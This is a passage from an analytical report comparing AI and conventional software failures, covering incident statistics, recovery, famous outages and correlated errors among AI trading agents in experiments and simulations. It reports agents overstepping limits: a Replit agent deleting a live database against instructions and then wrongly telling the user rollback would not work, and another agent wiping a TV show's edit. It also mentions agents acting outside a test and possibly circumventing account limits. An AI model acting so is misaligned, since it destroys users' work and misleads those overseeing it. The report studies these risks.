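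Slower detection was part of the reason AI incidents took longer to resolve. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents but 13.7% of the others, and incidents that people reported took longer to resolve. The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms, which took up engineers' time. The AI incidents took longer whatever kind of repair the engineers used.

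But the difficulty of understanding neural networks did not necessarily cause the delay. A model's faulty output was the main symptom in only 14.5% of the serious AI incidents the researchers examined closely. Nearly three-quarters came from infrastructure problems such as worn-out chips, incorrect settings or ordinary bugs in code. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so they had immature monitoring, which may have improved since early 2024. The researchers also measured time rather than money, and an hour's failure in a preview service with few customers may cost less than ten minutes' failure in an established one.

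### Undoing the damage

Coding agents usually come with features for recovering from mistakes, such as an undo command or saved copies of earlier work. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, found 128 public reports of people using such features in real work. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure. Rolling back the agent's changes worked completely in one report out of 15. Someone using the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. People mostly file reports when something breaks, so these numbers are not failure rates.

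Logs of the agent's actions were more useful, because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair it. They led to a full recovery in seven of 25 reports and did not fail outright in any. Good logs may therefore partly make up for the difficulty of understanding an agent.

Undoing changes to local files does not reverse effects on outside systems. Some research prototypes can offset an agent's mistaken action in an outside system, for instance by cancelling an order that the agent should not have placed. Hapuarachchi examined 38 agent tools in practical use, and none could do this. Most conventional programs cannot do it either, but their users are more likely to know in advance which outside systems the program will affect.

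An agent can also mislead people about whether recovery is possible. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) includes a July 2025 case in which an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The investor Jason Lemkin was using the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, in a trial project. According to the agent's messages, a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. If he had believed the messages, his poor understanding of the situation would have made the loss permanent.

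Recovery usually depends on backups rather than on the agent. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes how an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server and the backups failed. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of work. Backups also fail when no AI is involved. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by hand, found that several backup methods had not been working, and lost about six hours of customers' data.

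In cases where the reports made clear whether the harm was permanent, Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of it was at least partly so. This shows that people often cannot fully undo the damage agents cause, but without a similar figure for conventional programs, it doesn't show whether agents are worse in this respect.

### When AI makes losses smaller

AI can also shorten failures and help to reverse them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command did. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted their users less. The file system is conventional software, but the agents had to recognise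 the damage themselves.

AI can also help engineers find faults. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that a language model, given diagnostic data, correctly categorized the causes of up to 77% of past cloud incidents. Faster diagnosis usually shortens a failure, though an engineer who believes a wrong diagnosis may lose time.

Suppose that a fault costs $1 million a minute and staff usually take 30 minutes to stop it. If an AI monitor stops half of these faults after five minutes, the average loss per fault falls from $30 million to $17.5 million. But if the monitor also shut down a healthy system ten times for every real fault, at a cost of $1 million each time, these false alarms would cancel $10 million of the $12.5 million saving.

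AI can monitor conventional programs as well as learned ones, so it may make both kinds of accident less severe without changing which kind is worse. Monitoring would help learned systems more if their failures otherwise took longer to detect, as they did at Microsoft.

### Well-documented accidents compared

Some of the largest software accidents outside financial markets involved conventional programs, while most known accidents with AI agents have been fairly small. Several cases are documented well enough to compare their causes, losses and recovery.

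| Accident | What failed | Loss | Time to stop the failure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow, 2021 | Forecasts of house prices, partly from learned models | More than $500 million | Months | Zillow sold the homes, but the money was gone |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Conventional security software | An estimated $5.4 billion for large US companies | 78 minutes to withdraw the update | Days, with many repairs by hand |
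| Replit, July 2025 | AI agent | One customer's database | The deletion was over before he noticed | Full, using a rollback |
| AWS, October 2025 | Conventional automation software | Many companies' apps and websites offline | About 15 hours | Service restored |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Conventional code reading a learned system's data file | Many websites unreachable | About three hours for most traffic | Service restored within six hours |
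| AWS, December 2025 | AI agent with broad permissions | One service in one region | 13 hours | Service restored |

The property company Zillow had the largest loss involving a learned system. It bought houses to resell, using its own forecasts of their resale prices, and in some areas its automated estimate was the opening offer. In November 2021 it announced that it had paid too much for many homes and would close its home-buying business. It wrote off $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose at least another $240 million in the fourth. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, but journalists reported that managers had also raised offers to buy homes faster. A hand-written formula with the same forecasts and budget would have lost as much. Houses take months to sell, so Zillow bought thousands more before it could see how wrong the forecasts were.

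CrowdStrike's accident was about ten times as costly, and the fault did not involve machine learning. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update to its security software containing a rule that needed 21 pieces of information, when the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion.

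The two AWS accidents make a closer comparison, because both happened at the same company within about two months and lasted almost equally long. Their harm differed almost entirely because the two programs controlled different things. In October 2025, two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database service that many other services relied on. Amazon blamed this outage on a bug in automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Kiro's accident in December affected only a tool for tracking costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

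The accident at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, is harder to classify. The company uses a learned model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot, and sends the model a new data file every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions on 18 November doubled the size of this file. Ordinary code with room for 200 entries crashed when the file exceeded that limit, although the model used only about 60. The failure did not come from a wrong estimate by the model. At first some new files were good and others bad, so the system kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Failures in conventional software can also be confusing to diagnose, though here restoring an older file solved the main problem.

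AI had an even less direct role in outages at US banks and the National Security Agency in November 2026. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) links them to botched repairs for security flaws that AI had found. Staff had so many repairs to make that they could not test them all properly. AI may have made these accidents more likely by increasing the number of repairs, but the size of each loss depended on the system being repaired.

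### What a few cases can show

CrowdStrike's accident shows that conventional software can cause losses in the billions, and Replit's shows that an agent can destroy a database against instructions. But famous cases are a poor guide to average severity, as they are for trading losses. News coverage may make AI accidents look milder than they are. A law professor's missing lecture notes made the news because an AI deleted them, whereas a conventional program usually has to do far more damage to attract attention.

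Companies can also dispute whether AI was involved. Amazon said that only one of several outages on its shopping site in early 2026 had involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal page, and the company's systems then let the mistake spread. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings about what went wrong.

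Larger collections lack a comparison group of conventional accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* holds 487 records and separates real harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses severity ratings from 0 to 5 for nearly 1,500 incidents in a tracker from MIT. The ratings only rank incidents, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. They cannot be converted into dollars and compared with CrowdStrike's losses.

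*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of autonomous vehicle incidents were rated negligible or minor. But the ratings reflect analysts' views of what each incident meant for national security, not how badly people were hurt, and the paper calls for a standard severity scale. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says the analysis of AI incidents is still nascent and that finding broader trends will require a common taxonomy. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations said AI code had caused outages, but that figure doesn't show how large the losses from each outage were.

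Chen and colleagues' study of Microsoft remains the best comparison because it covers both AI and conventional services at one company. A stronger study would record the losses from each incident and compare AI with conventional programs that do the same job and have the same permissions.

### Whether greater capability changes the answer

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, who compiled the timeline of AI failures, argue that the severity of a failure depends on how general the AI is. They consider failures of narrow AI about as serious as ordinary failures of computer security. They think failures of general AI would have a fundamentally different impact, because a single failure of a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe with no chance of recovery.

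Their argument depends on more than high intelligence. The system would also have to control a great deal, whether people gave it that control or it took it, and people would have to be unable to stop it in time or to repair the damage. These factors already make some of today's software accidents more severe than others, but a very capable system could push several of them to an extreme at once. A conventional program cannot look for a way past the limits on its account, but a capable agent might, so the usual advice to limit exposure is more reliable for conventional software.

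In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent acted against a real software project outside the test, though the institute reported no resulting harm.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect a different kind of failure. They asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To find out, they gave models the same task many times and split the error into bias, the part that stays the same each time, and variance, the part that changes:

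incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose a trading agent should buy 100 shares. If it buys 150 every time, its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. If it buys 50 half the time and 150 the other half, it is right on average, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. In both cases, it misses by 50 shares every time.

The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several experiments, but not all. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

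Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If squared bias falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though total error falls from 100 to 20. Incoherence also doesn't measure how much harm an error does. An erratic command to a chemical plant can kill as many people as a deliberate one, and some of the worst disasters on record were industrial accidents. But an erratic system is less likely to keep working around people's attempts to stop it, so its failures should be shorter than those of a system that consistently pursues a harmful goal.

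Whichever of these predictions is right, greater capability will probably affect severity by changing what work people hand over. Hägele and colleagues expect failures to become more severe as people give AI broader and more consequential tasks. For example, if a model makes half as many mistakes, its owner may let it manage ten times as much money. If it loses the same share of the account in each accident, its accidents will be half as frequent but ten times as costly, so the expected harm will be five times as high.

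## Whether AI traders make the same mistakes at the same time

A firm can limit its own AI trader's losses, but it can't control the AI traders at other firms. If many of them make the same mistake at the same time, the combined loss can be far larger than any one firm's limit. Breeden worried that agents might cause this kind of correlated failure by responding to the same events in similar ways.

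### How shared errors add up

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million on a given day. Together they lose $10 million a day on average, whether or not their failures are related. If the failures are unrelated, about ten firms fail on a typical day, and their total loss rarely exceeds $20 million. If the firms always fail together, they lose nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $1 billion on the other.

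Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let s be the variance of one trader's error (its average squared size, if errors in each direction are equally common), N the number of traders and r the average correlation between two traders' errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together perfectly. Then:

variance of the average error = (1 − r)s/N + rs

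The first term shrinks as more traders join because their individual errors cancel out. The second term does not depend on N, so adding traders cannot reduce the total below it.

For example, suppose each trader should buy 100 shares but typically buys about 10 too many or too few, so that s is 100. The variance of the average error is then:

| Correlation | 10 traders | 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
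| r = 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| r = 0.5 | 55 | 50.05 |

Taking the square root converts these figures back into shares. With unrelated errors, the typical average error falls from 3.2 shares per trader to 0.3 as the group grows. With a correlation of 0.5, it only falls from 7.4 to 7.1. The total error of 1,000 traders is then typically about 7,100 shares, compared with about 320 if their errors are unrelated. Dividing s by the variance gives the number of independent traders whose average error would typically be the same size. For 1,000 traders with a correlation of 0.5, that number is only about two.

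### Programs written by different people

Conventional programs can fail together too, as copies of the same program did when CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of computers. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which describes the experiment with 27 versions mentioned earlier, casts doubt on whether running several separately written versions is safer.

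Students at two American universities each wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, which ran a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once in two of the tests.

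Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Experience didn't help much, since the program by the most experienced programmer of real-time systems shared several faults with others. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

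Some supporters of running several versions criticized the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and theirs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Still, it would be wrong to compare AI with imaginary conventional programs whose errors are unrelated. The distinction between AI and conventional software may also become less clear. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models write code cheaply. If one model writes every version, those conventional programs may share even more faults than the students' did.

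### How alike language models' errors are

Language models often make the same wrong predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

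Using more copies of one model helps just as little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found an even higher correlation in recommendations for real shares. From February to November 2026, Zhang collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks. When all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock, it was a unanimous "buy" more than 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so using all three models gave little more information than using one.

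That figure needs some care because near-unanimous calls almost guarantee correlated errors. When all three models output "buy" and the price falls, all three are wrong. Zhang also did not count recommendations to hold a share, which hides some disagreement. Zhang's own calls were even more one-sided, with 830 buys out of 833. The data show that consulting three models adds little to consulting one, but they don't show that AI investors are more alike than human ones.

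### An experiment with finance professionals

Traders can also all buy or all sell at once because they copy one another. Economists call this herding when traders ignore their own information to follow the crowd. In 2009 Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published a laboratory experiment on herding with 32 people who worked at financial institutions in London. In a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment with language models in place of the professionals.

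The participants traded an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 and started at a price of 50. Private signals, which were right 70% of the time, were white to suggest a value of 100 or blue to suggest 0. In each round, every trader decided how to respond to each colour. A computer then picked one trader and a signal, carried out that trader's decision for that signal, and adjusted the price. Everyone could see the trade but not the signal. Traders were herding if they chose to buy whatever the signal after most earlier traders had bought.

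In one version, the price took full account of earlier trades, so traders never gained by herding. For example, if the first trader bought, the price rose to 70. A second trader with a blue signal then had one good sign and one equally reliable bad sign. The asset was therefore worth 50 on average, so selling was right. In the other version, the price moved much less after each trade, because it was set as if there were only a 15% chance of any news about the asset. After several purchases, the asset could be cheap enough to buy even on a blue signal.

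Hansen and Lee used four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged their results. The published results of the original experiment do not show exactly how often the professionals herded, so Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated it by simulation in a revised version of their paper.

| Version of the experiment | Decision | Professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
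| Price took full account of earlier trades | Followed own signal on both colours | 46% | 61% |
| | Herded | 5% | 0% |
| Price moved less | Followed own signal on both colours | 51% | 97% |
| | Herded | 6% | 0% |

The professionals did not herd often, so the gap is only five or six percentage points. The models also avoided herding for a bad reason. They mostly ignored what earlier traders had done. In one round, four traders had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. Given those trades, the asset was worth about 83 even on a blue signal, so buying was right. Claude 3.7 looked only at the signal, put the value at 30 and chose to sell. In the version where the price moved less, herding would have been the profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions.

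The models did herd under some conditions. When the instructions told them that herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from about 4 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The professionals were not given this advice, so this result has no human comparison. Changing the colours also had a large effect. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, the models herded in about 9% of decisions. Llama 3 accounted for most of this herding, while Claude 3.5 traded in the wrong direction every time. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, behaved much the same whatever the colours. Telling the models to act like people partly driven by greed and fear did not make them herd.

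Hansen and Lee used these patterns of behaviour to simulate longer markets. Prices approached the asset's true value faster with AI traders than with professionals. When the simulated traders behaved like the models that could identify when herding was profitable, three-quarters of the markets ended within 0.13 of the true value. But in the worst market, the price was wrong by almost 100, the largest error possible. A few misleading signals can cause traders to herd toward the wrong price, so advice that improves most outcomes can also make rare failures very severe.

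Another experiment found AI traders steadier than people. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran markets in which 20 copies of one model traded an asset worth 14 units. The average price typically missed the true value by less than one unit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and by about 21 units in comparable markets with human traders. Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 produced price bubbles, but much smaller ones than people did. When six models traded together, one market out of three still had a noticeable bubble. The models' strategies also varied less than people's, which did no harm here because the better models were all roughly right.

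### When AI traders read the same news

Traders can act alike without watching each other. Ross, So and colleagues (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026) gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied in the asset's true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. Buying an underpriced asset helps to correct its price, so the researchers excluded the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value. They then measured how closely the remainder matched across models. The remainder could include sensible responses to analysts' opinions as well as mistakes.

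More capable models matched each other more closely, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' preferences between chatbots. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Adding more models of this kind could reduce the variance to about half that, 0.010, but no further. This implies an average correlation of about 0.5, as in the table above.

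Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds to find out how such similarity affects prices. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. Each simulated market contained copies of a single model and "noise traders", who placed random orders. As AI traders replaced noise traders, prices stayed closer to the true value. The AI traders had an accurate but noisy estimate of that value, so when they acted alike, they pushed the price toward it.

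In another set of markets, every AI trader read eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the displayed value was $120 and the price was $100. A trader who believed the displayed value was 25% too high would value the asset at $96 and sell, when buying was right. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in markets with only noise traders. When the comments were mixed, every order by an AI trader had pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading comments, 68% of a Gemini model's orders did, compared with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

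Planting false comments would be an attack rather than an accident. But a popular data service could publish a wrong estimate by mistake, and AI traders that trusted it might all respond the same way. The test was also unusually harsh, because the comments appeared in every round and never contradicted each other, while real traders can usually find someone who thinks the opposite.

### Buying models from different companies

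Buying models from different companies may do little to prevent firms' AI traders from making the same mistakes. In the study by Ross and colleagues, two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. The researchers suggest that capable models may learn the same patterns because their training data overlap. Training models to give answers people prefer could also make their responses more similar. Both processes would affect models from every company, but the study did not test either explanation.

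It was also a weak test of whether the company matters. Seven models form 21 pairs, but judging by the paper's list of models, only about three of those pairs came from the same company, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Each model also appears in six pairs, so there is less evidence for the link with capability than 21 independent comparisons would provide.

A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), did find that the company matters. It compared 349 models in pairs, using questions that both models got wrong. Models with the same developer or underlying architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer, but so were more accurate models. In another set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though the researchers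 knew of no direct relationship between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found error correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 among 15 small models, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Using models from different suppliers probably makes their errors somewhat less correlated, but far from independent.

It would help even less with errors in the information itself. If one news agency misreports a company's profits, models from four companies can all read the same report. Traders may also act alike for reasons unrelated to their models. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, the AI traders started with identical portfolios, so they tended to run out of cash or shares at about the same time.

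### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Traders in the experiments on herding and on misleading comments had different kinds of information, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, while Ross and colleagues showed every trader the same comments. Suppose 1,000 traders follow signals that are right 70% of the time. If each has a separate signal, about 700 trade in the right direction, and the majority is almost always right. If they all share one signal, there is a 30% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. A trader that relies on the information it receives and ignores the crowd therefore makes the market safer when traders have separate signals, but not when they share one.

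Hansen and Lee left the question of whether models think alike for later research, but they point out that if traders use AI to interpret news, their signals may become more similar, which would make markets move together more. Their experiment also contains a mistake that traders shared without copying each other. In one round, the price was 30, and all the traders using Claude 3.5 declined to trade on a blue signal because they valued the asset at exactly 30. They overlooked that earlier traders had mostly sold, which implied that the asset was worth less.

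In real markets, a fund may have its own research, but it also reads the same company accounts and analysts' ratings as its competitors. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, contrasts Hansen and Lee's findings with a study in which models copied analysts' ratings included in their instructions. It notes that nobody has tested which tendency dominates in live markets.

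### Whether competition drives AI traders apart

Traders often profit from doing something different from others, which might encourage AI traders to make different choices. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) examines this with a game in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose weaker models choose side A 60% of the time, while stronger models detect this and choose side B 80% of the time. The weaker models favour A by 20 percentage points and the stronger ones favour B by 60, so the two sides balance when a quarter of the players are strong (0.75 × 20 = 0.25 × 60). If the share of strong players rises further, B becomes the crowded side and the stronger models start to lose, unless some of them switch.

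In a pilot with 11 players, a single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though the results were noisy. With two or three copies the advantage disappeared, and with six the stronger model did worse. The researchers also gave each player a private random number, which the copies could have used to make different choices. Few choices followed the number, and the advantage did not return. A pilot with one pair of models is not conclusive, but it suggests that copies of a model may keep making similar choices even when that costs them money.

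### The missing comparison with rule-based traders

Neither Hansen and Lee nor Ross and colleagues included conventional trading programs. Comparing AI traders with the noise traders especially favors the noise traders, because their random orders are unrelated by design and comments can't mislead them. Comments wouldn't have misled a hand-written program that didn't read them, either. But if many such programs relied on one price feed and it failed, they could all trade in the wrong direction together. The funds that used portfolio insurance in 1987 sold together because they followed similar formulas. In a 2014 study of currency markets, Alain Chaboud and colleagues found signs that trading algorithms' strategies were highly correlated, though on average this did not seem to make the markets work worse.

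The experiments with AI were also small and artificial. Ross and colleagues simulated one asset and repeated each market only three to five times, and no trader in either study's AI experiments had real money at stake. Most of the models were at least a generation behind the best ones of late 2026. Newer models may be more alike if correlation keeps rising with capability, but they may also be better at recognising misleading information.

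The replacement test for correlation would have to compare a whole group of AI traders with the hand-written programs that firms would otherwise use. Suppose the errors of 1,000 AI traders have a correlation of 0.5, those of the same number of hand-written programs have a correlation of 0.2, and individual errors are equally large in both groups. The typical combined error would be about 58% larger with AI. If the hand-written programs had a correlation of 0.8 instead, the combined error would be about 21% smaller with AI. A larger combined error means a larger initial shock to prices, but how far prices then fall also depends on how other traders react. Researchers have begun to study this with simulated wealth-management agents.

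## Whether trading agents deepen crashes more than fixed rules do

Nobody can rerun a real crash with different traders, so a replacement test for a whole market needs a simulation. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, came close to such a test by simulating AI agents that each manage a client's savings, then replacing them with robo-advisers, automated services that adjust portfolios from time to time according to preset rules. The agents and the robo-advisers used identical assessments of which shares to own, but differed in how often they checked risk and how quickly they traded.

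### Inside the simulated market

The market contains shares in 20 large US companies. Kohli drew their daily price changes from real records for 1990 to 2022, in blocks averaging 20 trading days, so that bad days clustered as they do in reality. The agents' trades then pushed prices further up or down.

Each agent starts the day with a view of every share. Part of this view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the company that provides the model, and part reflects the client's circumstances. Leaving aside the agents' shared tendency to expect recent price trends to continue, the average correlation between two agents' views is:

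average correlation = (1 − p) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

Here p is the client's part, which Kohli set at 0.4, and c is the share of the rest that all models have in common. Kohli set c at 0.48, based on the similarities that Ross and colleagues measured. H measures how concentrated the providers are, from 1 if every client uses the same one to almost 0 if clients are spread across a great many. In September 2026 one company accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide, which puts H at 0.66 and the correlation at 0.49. The views of millions of agents would then be no more varied than those of about two independent investors. Even with an unlimited number of equally popular providers, they would be only as varied as those of about 3.5 investors.

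The agents then run a daily risk check. Half of them have a volatility target and sell some of a client's shares when prices swing too much. For example, a client who normally keeps 60% of their savings in shares has a target of 12% a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility doubles to 24%, the agent cuts the shareholding to 30% of savings. Three in ten agents have a rule that halves the shareholding once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

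The agents carry out the resulting trades at once. They also trade more after large price moves, because more clients open the app and ask questions then. About 10% of clients talk to their agent on a quiet day, compared with 40% after a market move twice the usual size. A robo-adviser applies the same risk rules, but only when it reviews a client's portfolio, once every 21 trading days. A market scare does not prompt extra reviews, and the reviews are staggered, so different clients' sales fall on different days.

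The effect of all this trading on a share's price follows a rule that researchers have observed in real markets:

price move = daily volatility × √(unabsorbed orders ÷ normal daily trading)

Unabsorbed orders are recent sales, minus recent purchases, that other investors have not yet offset. If a share usually moves 2% a day and the agents' unabsorbed sales equal a quarter of a day's trading, the price falls by 1%. Selling four times as much only doubles the fall. If the share becomes twice as volatile, the same sales lower the price by twice as much.

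Falling prices then feed back into the risk check. They raise measured volatility and deepen clients' losses, so more agents reach their limits and sell. Kohli gives a simplified formula for the total:

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − k)

Here k is the size of each new fall relative to the one before. If prices first drop by 2% and k is 0.5, the next rounds of selling add 1%, then 0.5% and so on, for a total of 4%. If k is 0.8, the total is 10%, and if k reaches 1, the fall never stops. More agents, stronger reactions and thinner trading all raise k. In the full simulation, the square root in the price rule makes k shrink as selling grows, so the selling normally stops by itself.

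### How much the agents' selling lowers prices

Kohli measured how far the agents' trades moved the whole market over each five-day period, and defined extreme selling as the fall that only the worst 1% of periods exceeded. This fall was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%. Increasing the agents' share fifteenfold made the fall about three and a half times as large.

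Extreme selling was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with agents as with robo-advisers, depending on their share of the market. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79, so the true ratio could be barely above 1. The margin is wide because Kohli ran each version only three times.

On ordinary days, the agents barely changed the market's volatility. It was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have had no warning.

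Extreme selling did not rise when more clients depended on the same model provider, even though their agents' views became more alike. An agent that prefers one company's shares usually pays for them by selling another's, so agents that agree can move individual share prices a lot without moving the whole market. When Kohli made the agents place larger trades based on their views, extreme moves in single shares rose from 3.90% to 4.85%, but extreme selling across the market stayed about the same. Ross and colleagues could not have seen this difference because their market had only one asset.

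What moves the whole market is agents cutting their shareholdings together, and the risk rules make them do that whatever they think of any particular company. Kohli tried several ways of preventing it:

| Change to the simulation | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | No measurable change |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
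| A cap on agents' total trading on days when it surges | 35% smaller |
| Spread trades, different settings and the cap together | 63% smaller |

The 63% reduction is due partly to a direct cap on how much the agents could trade, not only to spreading. But with the other two changes in place, the cap took effect on only 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when Kohli used it alone. Clients' risk-adjusted returns were not measurably worse.

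The best safeguard depended on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut extreme selling by 65%, while slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent instead sold after a 15% loss, slower trading cut extreme selling by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference. Clients with different mixes of investments already reach a 15% loss at different times, so varying that rule helped less.

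Kohli added random noise to each agent's views to make them differ. The agents then traded up to 11 times their portfolios' value in a year, which cost clients money and made extreme selling slightly worse.

Most of this supports the view that consequences depend on a program's position rather than on its algorithm. The harmful part of the system is a set of simple rules that programmers could have written decades ago, similar to portfolio insurance, and the remedies would work on any program that followed those rules. Kohli also used 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen features to test which measures would be useful for regulators to monitor. An index based on the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices predicted 56% of the variation in later extreme selling, while the concentration of model providers predicted none of it.

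### When one provider makes a mistake

Concentration did matter when one provider's model was wrong. Kohli made some agents too pessimistic for five days, as might happen if a provider's model misread the news or someone tampered with its data. The market fell by up to 1.05% when the provider served about 80% of clients, by 0.67% when it served 40%, and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When the same error reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3% however many providers there were.

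Replacing hand-written trading programs with AI makes a supplier's mistakes more severe if it means replacing many suppliers with a few. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies do it, while hundreds of firms can write their own trading rules. One could fairly object that AI itself still adds little to severity, because a provider's share of clients is just another kind of exposure, like the number of computers running CrowdStrike's software. But a trading firm that can limit its own account has no way to limit how many competitors use the same model.

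### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also replayed the real share prices from seven periods of market stress and added agents that held 10% of the market. The results for five of them show how much depends on the kind of crash:

| Period | Largest fall without agents | With agents | With agents and all three safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | 0.7 points deeper |
| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | 1.1 points shallower |
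| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper | 0.3 points deeper |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2022 | 17.8% | No clear change | No clear change |

The agents did the most harm in 2020, when prices collapsed within weeks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They deepened that fall by about 8.6 percentage points, from 39.7% to roughly 48%. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back as volatility eased, before prices reached their lowest point. This made the decline rougher but didn't increase the final loss.

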